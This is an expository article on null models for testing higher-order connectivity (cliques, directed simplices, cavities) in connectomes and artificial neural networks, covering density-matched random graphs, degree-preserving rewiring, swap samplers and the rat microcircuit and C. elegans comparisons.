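# Null models for higher-order connectivity in neural networks

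## Cliques, cavities, motifs and what a null model tests

In network research, a null model is a set of networks that share chosen properties with a real network and are otherwise random. Researchers count a pattern in the real network and in the random ones, then ask whether the difference needs an explanation. In neuroscience, the real network is usually a connectome, a map of the connections between neurons in all or part of a nervous system. In machine learning, it is an artificial neural network. Higher-order connectivity means patterns that involve three or more neurons at once, such as groups in which every neuron connects with every other. Many studies report that brains contain more of these patterns than chance would produce, but such results often depend on which null model a researcher chooses. One null model may preserve only the total number of connections, while another also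 preserves the number each neuron has, and the two can produce very different networks.

### Neural networks as graphs

A graph is a set of vertices and a set of edges, each joining two vertices. In a graph of nervous tissue, the vertices are neurons and the edges are synaptic connections. Reimann, Nolte and colleagues (2017), in *Cliques of Neurons Bound into Cavities Provide a Missing Link*, give every edge a direction because a chemical synapse passes signals only from the presynaptic neuron to the postsynaptic one. Electrical synapses let signals pass both ways, so an undirected graph suits them better. The paper's graphs contain no connection from a neuron to itself and at most one edge in each direction between two neurons, so ten synapses from one neuron onto another count as one edge. Two neurons that connect to each other have a reciprocal connection.

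A neuron's degree is its number of connections. In a directed graph, its in-degree is the number of incoming connections and its out-degree is the number of outgoing ones. Density is the share of possible connections that exist. N neurons have N(N − 1) possible directed connections, so a network with E connections has density E / (N(N − 1)).

An artificial neural network fits the same description, with units in place of neurons and weights in place of synapses. In the simplest kind, the units are arranged in layers, and each unit applies a nonlinear function to a weighted sum of the previous layer's activations plus a constant. Bleher (2026), in *The Tangled Web They Weave*, writes the step for a whole layer as a⁽ˡ⁾ = σ(W⁽ˡ⁾a⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾ + b⁽ˡ⁾), where the matrix W⁽ˡ⁾ holds the weights. Each nonzero weight defines a directed edge with that weight. If connections run only from one layer to the next,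 no three units can all connect with one another, so anyone looking for cliques must define edges by something other than the wiring. One option is to link units whose activations rise and fall together. Bleher instead links a group of units to another unit when suppressing the group changes that unit's activation.

Synapses also differ in strength, but cliques and motifs are defined by whether each connection is present or absent. A researcher can set a threshold and drop every weaker edge, but the choice of threshold is hard to justify. *Two's company, three (or more) is a simplex* (Giusti, Ghrist and Bassett, 2016) recommends a filtration, which applies every possible threshold in turn and records how the patterns appear and disappear.

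### Motifs, cliques and directed simplices

A motif is a small wiring pattern, usually of three or four neurons, that researchers count across the whole network. Some researchers reserve the word for patterns that occur more often than expected, but a count alone does not show that a pattern does. Three neurons can form thirteen different connected motifs when the direction of each connection is taken into account.

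Motif counts also depend on whether a match can include extra connections. Three neurons with the connections A→B, B→C, A→C and C→A contain the feedforward pattern A→B→C with its shortcut A→C, so they add one to a count of partial motifs. A count of induced motifs includes every connection among the three neurons, so the return connection C→A places them in a different pattern. *Signed motif analysis of the Caenorhabditis elegans neuronal network*, a study of the wiring of a small roundworm, reports both counts.

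A clique is a group of neurons in which every pair shares a connection, in one direction or both. A directed simplex is a clique whose neurons can be ordered so that each one connects to all later ones. Baldo, Baccalá and colleagues (2026) write it as a sequence of neurons v₀, v₁, …, vₖ with a connection from vᵢ to vⱼ whenever i < j, in *Directed Q-Analysis and Directed Higher-Order Connectivity on Digraphs*. The neuron v₀, which connects to all the others, is the source, and vₖ, which receives connections from all the others, is the sink. The dimension is the number of neurons minus one, so a single neuron has dimension 0, a connected pair 1, and a feedforward trio 2.

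The smallest clique that is not a directed simplex is a cycle of three neurons, A→B→C→A. It is a clique because every pair shares a connection. In a directed simplex of three neurons, the first neuron in the order must connect to both of the others, but each neuron in the cycle connects to only one. The cycle therefore counts only as three single connections when simplices are counted. If C→A were reversed to A→C, the three neurons would form a directed simplex with A as its source and C as its sink.

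If each connection is independently and equally likely to point either way, larger cliques are less likely to be directed simplices. Three one-way connections among three neurons can point in eight ways, of which six give a directed simplex and two give a cycle. For four neurons, Reimann and colleagues count 64 arrangements without reciprocal connections, of which 24 are directed simplices. In general, n! of the 2^(n(n−1)/2) ways to direct the connections among n neurons give a directed simplex, so the share falls from 75% at n = 3 to 37.5% at n = 4 and about 12% at n = 5.

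Reciprocal connections, by contrast, raise the simplex count. *Specific inhibition and disinhibition in the higher-order structure of a cortical connectome* states explicitly that the definition of a directed simplex allows backward connections but does not require them. The same neurons in a different order count as a different simplex, so three neurons with reciprocal connections between every pair form six directed simplices of dimension 2, one for each ordering. In a network with many reciprocal connections, those connections therefore account for part of the high simplex count.

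### Cavities and Betti numbers

Topologists turn a network into a shape by filling in its cliques. Each neuron becomes a point, each connection a line segment, each clique of three a solid triangle, and each clique of four a solid tetrahedron. Larger cliques become higher-dimensional simplices. If two cliques share neurons, their shapes meet along the corner, edge or face that those neurons span. The result is called the flag complex, or clique complex. The directed flag complex is built the same way but fills in only directed simplices.

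A cavity is a hole that cliques enclose and no larger cliques fill. *The importance of the whole* (Sizemore, Phillips-Cremins and colleagues, 2019) compares it to an underwater bubble, which must be empty and completely surrounded by water. The Betti number βₙ is the number of independent cavities of dimension n. β₁ is the number of unfilled loops, and β₂ is the number of hollows like the inside of a ball. β₀ is instead the number of separate pieces of the network.

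If direction is ignored, four neurons connected in a ring (A–B, B–C, C–D and D–A) enclose one cavity. The ring contains no clique of three neurons, so nothing fills the cavity and β₁ = 1. Adding the diagonal A–C creates two such cliques, ABC and ACD. Each counts as a solid triangle, and together they fill the cavity, so β₁ drops to 0.

The arithmetic behind the example carries over to networks of any size. A connected network has as many independent loops as it has links minus nodes plus one, a formula that *Totally homogeneous networks* sets beside the definition of the Betti numbers. The ring has 4 − 4 + 1 = 1 loop and no triangles to fill it. With the diagonal there are 5 − 4 + 1 = 2 independent loops, and the two triangles fill both. For higher dimensions Reimann and colleagues write a matrix ∂ₙ that records which simplices of dimension n − 1 lie on the boundary of which simplices of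 dimension n, with entries 0 and 1 and with 1 + 1 = 0. Then

βₙ = nullity(∂ₙ) − rank(∂ₙ₊₁).

The nullity is the number of independent closed shells of dimension n, and the rank is the number of them that larger simplices fill.

Taking the direction of connections into account can change the number of cavities in the same drawing. If the ring runs A→B→C→D→A and the diagonal runs A→C, then A, B and C form a directed simplex, but A, C and D form a cycle, which stays empty, so one cavity remains. Similarly, a three-neuron cycle is a solid triangle in the flag complex but an open loop in the directed one. A Betti number is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which complex it comes from.

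Both complexes are determined entirely by the list of pairwise connections. "Higher-order" here describes how those connections are arranged and does not imply that three neurons act jointly. Giusti and colleagues illustrate the difference with three brain regions, which might be active in rotating pairs but never all at once, or might always be active together. Every pair is correlated in both cases, so the correlation graph is the same triangle. The flag complex fills in that triangle both times, although the three regions are jointly active only in the second case.

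### How the test works

A network with more connections tends to have more cliques. Comparing a network with a null model tests whether a pattern goes beyond what simpler properties would produce. These properties, called lower-order statistics, include density, degrees, the distances between neurons, and the numbers of smaller cliques.

A small invented network of eight neurons and seven connections, with direction ignored, illustrates the steps. Four of the neurons form a clique, which takes six connections; another two share the seventh, and the last two have none. The researcher first chooses a statistic, such as the number of three-neuron cliques, which is four here because a clique of four contains four trios. The researcher then chooses what to hold fixed, in this example only the numbers of neurons and connections. The next step is to draw many random networks with eight neurons and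 seven connections and count the three-neuron cliques in each. This case is small enough to work out in full. The 1,184,040 possible networks contain 0.60 three-neuron cliques on average, and only 1,540 of them contain four or more.

Researchers commonly summarize the comparison with a z-score or a rank-based p-value. The z-score is the observed count minus the null mean, divided by the null standard deviation; here it is 5.0. The p-value is the share of random networks whose count is at least as high as the observed one; here it is 0.0013. By either measure, the network has unusually many cliques compared with the null model.

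A null model can also fix each neuron's degree, so that four neurons have three connections each, two have one, and two have none. Only thirteen networks meet these conditions: the observed network and twelve others, which contain two three-neuron cliques each. The null mean rises to 2.15 and the p-value to 1/13, or about 0.08, which is no longer significant at the usual threshold of 0.05. The z-score is still 3.5, but z-scores can mislead when the null counts do not follow a bell curve. The observed count of four cliques is high for a network with seven connections, but much less remarkable once the degrees are fixed.

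The comparison tests only whether the network contains more of the pattern than the fixed properties imply. A significant excess means that those properties together do not account for the count. It does not show what does account for it, or whether the pattern helps an animal or a program to do anything. Nor does the absence of an excess show that the fixed properties produced the pattern. In the invented network, the degrees account for most of the cliques, but the four neurons could equally have high degrees because something wired them into a clique.

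*Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience* uses the term "strawman model" for a null model that fixes too few properties, leaving out facts about the brain that overlap with the proposed discovery. For example, neurons tend to connect to near neighbours, and this alone produces triangles, because two neurons that are close to a third are probably close to each other. A null model that ignores distance will therefore make almost any measure of clustering look significant. Researchers can then propose one measure after another, find each one significant, and end up with several names for the fact that connections are short. The article instead proposes a benchmark model, whose random networks match everything important that is already known about the system and are otherwise as random as possible.

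### Controls from loose to strict

One control is stricter than another if it fixes everything the other does and something more. The table lists controls for connectomes first, roughly from loose to strict, then those used mainly on artificial networks.

| Control | What it holds fixed | What it leaves to chance |
|---|---|---|
| Density-matched random graph (Erdős–Rényi graph) | Numbers of neurons and connections | Which neurons connect |
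| Degree-preserving randomisation | The same numbers, and every neuron's in-degree and out-degree | Each neuron's partners |
| Distance-dependent control | How common connections are at each distance, sometimes for each pair of cell types | Partners at a similar distance |
| Neuron-shape control | The places where an axon passes close to a dendrite, and the number of connections | Which of these places hold a connection |
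| Degree-and-distance control | Degrees exactly, lengths of connections approximately | Partners that satisfy both conditions |
| Clique-count control | Numbers of cliques or simplices, often approximately | Depends on the version; in one, the directions of the connections |
| Layered baseline | Sizes of the layers, and the rule about which layers connect | Connections or weights within that rule |
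| Weight shuffling | The wiring and the set of weights, usually layer by layer | Which connection has which weight |
| Activation shuffling | The activation values of each unit | Which values occur together in different units |
| Untrained control | Architecture, inputs and the method of setting initial weights | The initial weights, with no training afterwards |

Degree-preserving randomisation is the most widely used null model for brain networks, according to *A simulated annealing algorithm for randomizing weighted networks* (Milisav, Bazinet and colleagues, 2024). It usually works by swapping the endpoints of pairs of connections, and is also called Maslov–Sneppen rewiring or, more loosely, the configuration model. Milisav and colleagues extend it to weighted networks, so that the total weight at each neuron also stays nearly the same. They also distinguish methods that match the degrees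 in every random network from methods that keep them "fixed" only on average over the whole set, so that any single network may miss the target.

A control in this list does not necessarily preserve everything that the one above it preserves. Degree-preserving randomisation ignores neurons' positions, and a distance-dependent control can remove most of a highly connected neuron's connections. In *Spatial continuity of neurons explains non-random network architecture*, Reimann, Egas Santander and colleagues (2026) use both because each rules out an explanation that the other does not. *Contributions of network structure, chemoarchitecture and diagnostic categories* uses a combined control that keeps degrees exactly and connection lengths approximately. One clique-count control in *Heterogeneous and higher-order cortical connectivity undergirds efficient, robust, and reliable neural codes*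 keeps every connected pair and changes only the directions of the connections and the location of the reciprocal ones. This roughly preserves the number of simplices in each dimension, so the test has to use a property other than the simplex count, such as where among the simplices the reciprocal connections fall.

Adding constraints to a null model can also lower the expected count. If the random networks must be layered, with connections only from one layer to the next, the expected number of three-unit cliques in the wiring is zero, and the null model could not reproduce even one such clique found in the real network. A null model that fixed every property of the observed network would contain only that network, so no comparison could show a difference.

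Untrained controls differ somewhat from other null models because they reproduce how a network was created instead of selected features of the finished network. Bleher builds directed simplices from trained networks and from randomly initialised networks of the same architecture. The trained and untrained networks differ in their weights and in whatever follows from them, so a pattern equally common in both is not evidence of learning.

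## Random graphs matched only for density

The loosest standard control keeps the numbers of neurons and connections and places the connections at random. Researchers either fix the exact number of connections and draw their positions, as in the eight-neuron example above, or connect each ordered pair of neurons independently with probability p, the density of the real network. In the second version, the total varies slightly from graph to graph. With millions of connections the two versions hardly differ, and the second makes the expected simplex counts easy to calculate.

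### The expected number of directed simplices

A directed simplex of dimension d has d + 1 neurons in a definite order. In a network of n neurons there are n choices for the source, n − 1 for the next neuron, and so on down to n − d for the sink, which makes n(n − 1)…(n − d) ordered groups. To form a directed simplex, a group needs one forward connection for every pair, and d + 1 neurons make d(d + 1)/2 pairs. Since the connections are independent, the probability that all of them exist is p multiplied by itself d(d + 1)/2 times. The expected number of directed simplices is therefore

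E[S_d] = n(n − 1)…(n − d) · p^(d(d+1)/2).

The formula holds even though the groups overlap, because expected values add whether or not the events are independent. It leaves out backward connections because they are optional. *First Betti number of the path homology of random directed graphs* (2021) proves the same result as a lemma.

The two parts of the formula have opposite effects as dimension increases. Each extra dimension adds one more neuron to choose, which multiplies the number of candidate groups by roughly n. But the new neuron must receive a connection from every neuron already in the group, so the step from dimension d to dimension d + 1 multiplies the expected count by (n − d − 1) · p^(d+1). With n = 31,000 and p = 0.008, the approximate figures for the rat microcircuit described below, going from single neurons to connections multiplies the count by 248, and going from connections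 to three-neuron simplices multiplies it by about 2. The next three factors are 0.016, 0.00013 and 0.000001. The expected count therefore rises until dimension 2, then falls by a larger factor at each step.

Because the expected simplex count depends on such a high power of p, any unevenness in connection density has a larger effect in higher dimensions. Suppose a network consists of m equal groups of neurons, with random wiring within each group and no connections between groups. To keep the same total number of connections, each group must be m times as dense as the whole network. For large networks, the number of directed simplices then exceeds the density-matched expectation by a factor of m^(d(d−1)/2). With two groups, the factor is 2 in dimension 2, 8 in dimension 3, 64 in dimension 4 and 1,024 in dimension 5. The division into two groups is enough to produce this growing excess, without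 any specifically high-dimensional structure.

### Counts in a reconstructed rat microcircuit

The best-known comparison of this kind is the 2017 study by Reimann and colleagues. Their network is the Blue Brain Project's computer reconstruction of a small piece of rat neocortex, with about 31,000 neurons and 8 million connections. The project's researchers did not trace these connections in tissue but generated them from experimental data on cell types, cell densities, neuron shapes and synaptic connectivity. They then tested the result against separate anatomical and physiological measurements. Parts of the procedure are random, so it can produce many versions of the same circuit. The study used 42 versions, with seven for each of five rats, based on the layer heights and cell densities measured in that animal, and seven more based on the average measurements.

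All the versions contained directed simplices up to dimension 6 or 7, and some had as many as 80 million of dimension 3. At p = 0.008 the formula gives about 0.24 million for dimension 3, so a version with 80 million had over 300 times the expected number. This ratio is sensitive to rounding because the formula raises p to the sixth power. Exactly 8 million connections among 31,000 neurons would give a density of 0.0083 and an expected count of 0.31 million, which would reduce the ratio to roughly 260.

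An earlier version of the study, *Topological Analysis of the Connectome of Digital Reconstructions of Neural Microcircuits* (Dłotko, Hess and colleagues, 2016), gives rough averages for the other dimensions. The table compares them with the formula.

| Dimension | Neurons | Expected at p = 0.008 | Reconstruction, order of magnitude | Approximate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 15 million | 100 million | 7 |
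| 3 | 4 | 240,000 | 100 million | 400 |
| 4 | 5 | 31 | 10 million | 300,000 |
| 5 | 6 | 0.00003 | 100,000 | 3 billion |
| 6 | 7 | 3 × 10⁻¹³ | 1,000 | 4 × 10¹⁵ |

An expected count of 0.00003 means that at most one random graph in about 32,000 would contain any simplex of dimension 5. The reconstruction had around 100,000 of these simplices. Reimann and colleagues remark that the relative differences from their controls increased markedly with dimension, and the last column, taken alone, could be read as evidence that the circuit becomes more organised as the dimension rises.

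If the network of separate groups had seven groups, its excess would be 7 in dimension 2, 343 in dimension 3 and about 118,000 in dimension 4, not far from the values in the table. The reconstruction clearly exceeds it only in dimension 5, with 3 billion against about 280 million. Although the microcircuit does not consist of seven disconnected pieces, a purely random arrangement within crude clusters would produce much of the same growth. The enormous ratios in the higher dimensions are therefore largely the excess in dimension 2 raised to a power, and they add less evidence than their size suggests.

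Reimann and colleagues also looked for directed simplices in slices of rat cortex. In 55 experiments, they recorded from up to 12 neurons at once, stimulating one cell at a time to see which others responded. They found a substantial number of simplices up to dimension 3 and one of dimension 4. When they simulated the same sampling in the reconstruction, the counts fell off with dimension in a similar way but were lower than in the tissue. The simplices are therefore not just an artefact of the reconstruction, which may even contain too few.

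It is harder to judge how surprising these simplices are, because the experiments sampled large pyramidal cells close together in layer 5. Fifty-five groups of 12 neurons contain 653,400 ordered groups of four. At the density of the whole microcircuit, the expected number of directed simplices of dimension 3 among them is about 0.0000002. But neighbouring cells connect far more often than that. *Spatial continuity of neurons explains non-random network architecture* gives a connection probability of 6.5% for layer 5 pyramidal cells within 100 micrometres of one another in mouse visual cortex. At that density the expected number is about 0.05. A substantial number of simplices exceeds either expectation, but the choice of density alone changes the expectation nearly 300,000-fold.

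### The three controls

Reimann and colleagues built three kinds of control for their 2017 comparison, which did not rest on density alone. Each control had the same numbers of neurons and connections as the reconstruction.

The first null model was a set of five random graphs matched to the circuit only in connection density. They do not preserve the neurons' positions, shapes or types, or the number of connections each neuron makes.

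For the second control, the researchers kept the three-dimensional model neurons in place and applied Peters' rule, which holds that neurons connect at random wherever an axon passes close to a dendrite. They listed all pairs in which the axon of one neuron came within 1 micrometre of a dendrite of the other, then deleted pairs at random until as many remained as the circuit has connections. This control preserves the shapes and positions of individual neurons but omits whatever determines which of the possible contacts become connections. In the 2016 version, Dłotko and colleagues set the limit at 3 micrometres and obtained about 16 times as many pairs as the circuit has connections, so the random deletion removed about 15 in every 16. A simplex of dimension 3 survives this deletion only if all six of its connections do, which happens about once in 17 million cases.

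The third control shuffled the connections of the reconstruction. The researchers divided them into 3,025 blocks, one for each combination of sending and receiving cell among the 55 neuron types, and split each block by the distance between the two cell bodies, in steps of 75 micrometres. They then gave every connection a new target of the same type, chosen at random from the same distance range. The shuffled circuit has the same number of connections from one cell type to another at each distance, but it doesn't preserve the influence of individual neurons' shapes on which ones connect. For example, if a cell's axon grows mainly to the left, its connections in the reconstruction will lie mostly on that side, but in the control they spread over all the neurons of the right type at the right distance.

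All three controls had far fewer directed simplices than the reconstruction in every dimension above 1. The reconstructions also had some cavities of dimension 5, while the third control had none above dimension 4 and the other two had none above dimension 3. Testing whether this difference in cavities is surprising would require controls that also match the simplex counts. Reimann and colleagues concluded that the detailed shapes of neurons are a crucial factor in forming cliques and cavities, but left the exact mechanism open.

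None of the three controls fixed both the in-degree and the out-degree of every neuron. The density-matched graphs don't preserve degrees at all. Under Peters' rule, a large neuron tends to keep more connections than a small one because it passes close to more of its neighbours, but its total need not match the number in the reconstruction. The third control comes closest because it redraws only the target of each connection, which, read literally, implies that every neuron keeps its out-degree. In-degrees can still change, and neurons of the same type in similar positions will end up with similar in-degrees. The corresponding shuffle in the 2016 version preserved neither in-degree nor out-degree, because it placed connections anywhere within the same block and distance range.

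### Density-only comparisons of *C. elegans*

To find out whether high-dimensional simplices are common across nervous systems, Reimann and colleagues also analyzed part of the nearly complete connectome of the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans*. This part had 6,393 directed chemical synapses, and it again contained many more high-dimensional simplices than a random circuit. They describe the random circuit only as having the same number of neurons, and they mention no counterpart to the two controls that included biological detail. The worm result is therefore much weaker evidence than the rat result, although they cite both in their discussion to suggest that such structures are a general phenomenon across nervous systems.

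Shi, Chen and colleagues (2021) made a similar comparison in *Computing Cliques and Cavities in Networks*, this time explicitly matched for density. They mainly aimed to develop algorithms that find every clique in a network and locate its cavities, and they used the worm as the test case. They ignored the direction of connections, which left 297 neurons and 2,148 links, and compared this network with a random graph that had the same number of nodes and links.

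The worm had 3,241 cliques of three neurons and the random graph had 524. For cliques of four, the counts were 2,010 and 4. The worm also had 801 cliques of five neurons, 240 of six, 40 of seven and 2 of eight, while the random graph had none larger than four. Without directions, the order of the neurons no longer matters, so the expected count must be divided by the number of orderings, (d + 1)!. With a density of 4.9%, the formula then gives 504 cliques of three neurons, 4.3 of four and 0.0014 of five. These values agree well with the random graph's counts, so Shi and colleagues could have made nearly the same comparison without generating a random graph.

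Whether the worm's connectome has more or fewer cavities than the random graph depends on the dimension. The random graph had 1,332 one-dimensional cavities and the worm only 139. Both networks have 297 nodes and 2,148 links in a single connected piece, so each has 1,852 independent loops. The random graph has so few triangles that they fill only 520 of these loops, while the worm's triangles fill 1,713. The worm also had 121 two-dimensional and 4 three-dimensional cavities, and the random graph had none of either.

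### Unequal degrees

The main weakness of a density-matched graph is that its neurons vary far too little in their number of connections. With 31,000 neurons and a density of 0.008, the average in-degree is 248 and the standard deviation only about 16, so almost every neuron receives between 200 and 300 connections. Real neurons vary much more, and a minority have very large numbers of connections. These neurons often connect to one another simply because they connect to so many cells, which creates more cliques than a density-matched graph has.

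Even modest differences in how many connections neurons have can greatly increase the number of cliques. Suppose that half the neurons have three times as many incoming and outgoing connections as the other half, and that the wiring is otherwise random. The probability of a connection is then 2.25p between two neurons of the first kind, 0.75p between neurons of different kinds and 0.25p between two of the second. The overall density is still p, but the expected number of directed simplices rises about 2-fold in dimension 2, 9-fold in dimension 3, 110-fold in dimension 4 and 3,100-fold in dimension 5. Compared with a density-matched random graph, this network would therefore have an excess of cliques that grows with dimension, as in the rat and the worm, even though its wiring has no tendency to complete cliques.

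This objection applies fully to the worm comparisons, because their only control was a random graph. Reimann and colleagues can answer much of it for the rat. They stress that the reconstruction had far more simplices than even the controls that closely resembled it and dropped only some of its biological constraints. The Peters' rule control lets large neurons have more connections than small ones, and the third control preserves the differences between cell types and probably each neuron's out-degree. If unequal degrees between large and small cells, or between cell types, were the whole explanation, the simplex counts in these two controls should have been much closer to those in the reconstruction.

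The same study found that the number of simplices a neuron belongs to depends on its degree, which depends on the neuron's size, but none of the controls held both in-degree and out-degree at their actual values. The 2017 results therefore cannot show how much of the excess comes from individual degrees and how much comes from which neurons connect to each other. An excess did remain under later, stricter controls.

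## Randomisation that keeps every neuron's degree

Degree-preserving randomisation shuffles which neurons connect to each other but keeps each neuron's in-degree and out-degree. If the original network has more cliques than the randomised networks, unequal degrees alone cannot explain the excess.

Fosdick, Larremore and colleagues (2016), in *Configuring Random Graph Models with Fixed Degree Sequences*, trace the approach to 1938, when Moreno and Jennings asked 26 girls at a training school to name three preferred dining partners each. They compared the answers with seven networks that they had randomised by hand, in which every girl still named three partners but the number of girls who named her could change. In 1979 the ecologists Connor and Simberloff argued that randomisations in studies of birds on islands should preserve both the number of species on each island and the number of islands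 each species occupies.

The version neuroscientists use goes back to two papers from 2002. In one of them, *Specificity and stability in topology of protein networks*, Maslov and Sneppen rewired yeast protein networks while keeping each protein's in-degree and out-degree. They found 20 interactions among 15 of the most connected proteins, compared with 56 ± 7.5 in the rewired networks, so these hubs connect to one another much less than their degrees imply. Comparison with a density-matched graph could not have revealed this, because such a graph has no hubs.

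In *Network motifs*, Milo, Shen-Orr and colleagues (2002) applied the same control to small wiring patterns. One of their networks was the roundworm's, which had 252 neurons and 509 connections because they kept only pairs joined by at least five synapses. It contained 125 feedforward loops, in which one neuron connects to a second and both connect to a third. The randomised networks had 90 ± 10, which gives a z-score of 3.7. The formula for directed simplices gives about 8 for a density-matched graph of the same size. The worm therefore has about 117 more loops than the density-matched graph, and fixing the degrees accounts for about 82 of them. The remaining excess is still significant, but the worm has 1.4 times as many loops as the randomised networks, compared with 15 times as many as the density-matched graph.

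### Exchanging the targets of two connections

The usual way to build the random networks is the double edge swap, which changes two connections at a time:

1. Choose two connections at random, A→B and C→D.
2. Exchange their targets, which gives A→D and C→B.
3. Reject the exchange if it would connect a neuron to itself or duplicate an existing connection. The network then stays as it was.
4. Count the attempt as a step, whether or not it succeeded, and choose two connections again.
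5. After a large number of steps, keep the resulting network as one random sample.

A and C still send the same number of connections, and B and D still receive the same number, so no neuron's degree changes. In an undirected network, the two links can be rewired in two ways, as A–D and C–B or as A–C and B–D, and the program picks one at random.

This basic version treats a reciprocal connection as two separate one-way connections. Swaps soon break most reciprocal pairs, and few new ones form in a sparse network. Because reciprocal connections raise the number of directed simplices, part of any excess over this null may come from reciprocity alone. Motif studies therefore usually fix a third number for each neuron, its count of reciprocal partners. The program then swaps reciprocal pairs only with each other and rejects any swap of one-way connections that would create a new pair. Milo, Shen-Orr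 and colleagues did this for the worm, so reciprocity cannot explain the excess of feedforward loops they found.

### Why rejected swaps must count

Swapping is a random walk through the networks that have the right degrees, and some allow many more valid swaps than others. If the program counts only successful swaps, it visits the networks with many valid swaps too often. Fosdick and colleagues prove that counting the current network again after each rejected swap removes this bias. Every network then has the same number of possible proposals, and exactly one proposal undoes each successful swap. In the long run, the walk therefore visits all the networks equally often.

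*On the uniform generation of random graphs with prescribed degree sequences*, by Milo, Kashtan and colleagues, uses a small network to show how large the error can be. One neuron has ten outgoing connections, another has ten incoming connections, and each of ten intermediate neurons has one incoming and one outgoing connection. Ninety-one networks have these degrees. In one, the first neuron connects to all the intermediates, and they all connect to the last. In each of the other 90, the first neuron connects directly to the last, and one intermediate neuron receives its input from another intermediate neuron.

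The 20 connections form 190 pairs. In the single network, 90 of these pairs allow a valid swap, compared with 17 in each of the other 90 networks. A program that counts only successful swaps visits networks in proportion to these numbers, so it samples the single network with probability 90 / (90 + 90 × 17), or 1 in 18, instead of the correct 1 in 91. The single network has no feedforward loops and the others have eight each. This bias lowers the null mean slightly, from 7.9 to 7.6, but more than doubles the null standard deviation, from 0.83 to 1.83.

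Fosdick and colleagues note that incorrect programs tend not to count rejected swaps. Maslov and Sneppen write only that the program selects a new pair of connections after an aborted step, so a programmer could count that step or not. In larger networks the consequences can be mild. *Auditing bipartite motif interpretations* (Shao, 2026) reports that Shao's own public code counted only accepted swaps. Only 13% of proposed swaps were accepted in the network studied, but correcting the code changed the z-scores by at most 0.27.

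### The configuration model and stub matching

Another method builds each random network from scratch. It gives every neuron a loose end, or stub, for each incoming and outgoing connection, then joins outgoing stubs to incoming ones at random. The name "configuration model" comes from the mathematician Béla Bollobás, who called each result a configuration. Fosdick and colleagues use the term for any uniform distribution over networks with given degrees. Other authors use it for stub matching itself, which can produce self-connections and duplicates, so readers cannot tell from the name alone which networks a study allowed.

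To exclude self-connections and duplicates correctly, the program must discard the whole network whenever either appears and start again. In a network with hubs it may almost never finish, because two hubs will nearly always get more than one connection between them. A common shortcut is to reject only the offending pair of stubs and draw another, but this makes some networks more likely to be drawn than others. Milo, Shen-Orr and colleagues had used such a sampler, and Oliver King pointed out the bias. For the worm's feedforward loops, Milo, Kashtan and colleagues later obtained a null mean of 94.5 (z-score 3.0) with the shortcut and 88.3 (z-score 3.6) with swapping, so the bias had made the finding look slightly weaker.

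### Cycles that swaps cannot reverse

In directed networks, swaps alone sometimes cannot reach every network with the right degrees. The smallest case is a cycle of three neurons, A→B→C→A. The reversed cycle has the same degrees, since each neuron still has one incoming and one outgoing connection, but swaps cannot reach it. Exchanging the targets of A→B and B→C would give A→C and B→B, which is a self-connection. The other two pairs fail in the same way, so the program would always return the original cycle.

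Adding a second kind of move, which reverses all three connections of such a cycle at once, solves this problem. Berger and Müller-Hannemann (2009) prove in *Uniform Sampling of Undirected and Directed Graphs with a Fixed Degree Sequence* that swaps and cycle reversals together can reach every network with the given degrees. Many networks do not need the extra move. For example, if the network also contains a connection D→E between two other neurons, four ordinary swaps involving that connection can reverse the cycle.

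Berger and Müller-Hannemann show that when swaps without the reversal cannot reach every possible network, the networks fall into separate groups that are copies of one another except for the direction of certain cycles. Each group therefore contains the same motif counts in the same proportions, so a program stuck in one group still gives the right null distribution for cliques or directed simplices. However, it gives wrong results for particular connections, such as the number of shortest paths through A→B.

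### How many swaps are enough

After only a few swaps, the randomised network still closely resembles the real one, so stopping too early makes the observed count look more ordinary than it is. Milo, Kashtan and colleagues found that about 100 attempted swaps per connection were more than enough for many networks. In the gene-regulation network of the bacterium *E. coli*, the average number of feedforward loops settled after about one swap per connection.

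Mathematical guarantees are much weaker. Greenhill and Sfragara (2017), in *The switch Markov chain for sampling irregular graphs and digraphs*, prove that the walk mixes rapidly in directed networks if swaps can reach every network and no in-degree or out-degree exceeds a quarter of the square root of the number of connections. They also require every neuron to have at least one incoming and one outgoing connection. With the worm's 509 connections, the limit would be five in each direction, which hubs easily exceed. "Rapidly" means only that the number of steps grows as some power of the network's size. One bound that Fosdick and colleagues quote for undirected networks grows with the 14th power of the largest degree and roughly the tenth power of the number of links, which is far more steps than anyone could run. Researchers instead check whether the null mean stays the same when they run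 the program longer. When Shao increased the number of attempts from 12 to 500 per connection, the null means changed by less than 0.1%.

### Exact degrees and average degrees

The Chung–Lu model fixes degrees only on average. It connects each pair of neurons independently, with a probability proportional to the product of their intended degrees. It needs no swapping, and its statistics are easy to calculate. But a neuron with an intended degree of 35 will typically have 29 to 41 connections in a given random network.

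Because of this extra variation, the two kinds of model can give different results for the same data. In a model with average degrees, each neuron tends to form a certain number of connections, whereas in a model with exact degrees it always forms the observed number. Neither model is wrong, but some counts that can vary in the first are fixed in the second.

### How many triangles the degrees produce

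For sparse networks, a short calculation shows how many triangles to expect from the degrees alone. Suppose an undirected network has N neurons, neuron i has degree kᵢ, and the mean degree is ⟨k⟩. Each of neuron i's connections ends at one of about N⟨k⟩ stubs, of which kⱼ belong to neuron j. The probability that the two neurons connect is therefore about kᵢkⱼ/(N⟨k⟩). In a triangle every neuron needs two connections, and after the first it has only kᵢ − 1 stubs left, so it contributes a factor kᵢ(kᵢ − 1). Summing over all trios gives

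E[triangles] = (1/6) · ((⟨k²⟩ − ⟨k⟩)/⟨k⟩)³,

where ⟨k²⟩ is the mean of the squared degrees. The same expression appears in Itzkovitz, Milo and colleagues, in *Subgraphs in random networks*, who derive approximate formulas for all thirteen connected three-neuron motifs. A density-matched graph has about ⟨k⟩³/6 triangles, so fixing the degrees multiplies the expected number by

((⟨k²⟩ − ⟨k⟩)/⟨k⟩²)³.

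If half the neurons have degree 5 and half have degree 35, the mean degree is 20 and the mean squared degree is (25 + 1,225)/2 = 625. The factor is (605/400)³, or about 3.5. If the network is sparse, a density-matched graph would contain about 1,330 triangles and a degree-preserving one about 4,610, regardless of the number of neurons.

A degree-preserving null can also have slightly fewer expected triangles than a density-matched one. If every neuron had degree 20, the factor would be (380/400)³, or 0.86. The degrees in a density-matched graph vary just enough to make the factor 1. The Chung–Lu model with intended degrees of 5 and 35 gives a factor of 3.8. Its degrees vary around those values, which adds about 10% to the number of triangles expected if the degrees were fixed.

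For feedforward loops, the relation between each neuron's in-degree and out-degree matters too. With K for out-degree and R for in-degree, Itzkovitz and colleagues give

E[feedforward loops] = ⟨K(K − 1)⟩ · ⟨RK⟩ · ⟨R(R − 1)⟩ / ⟨K⟩³.

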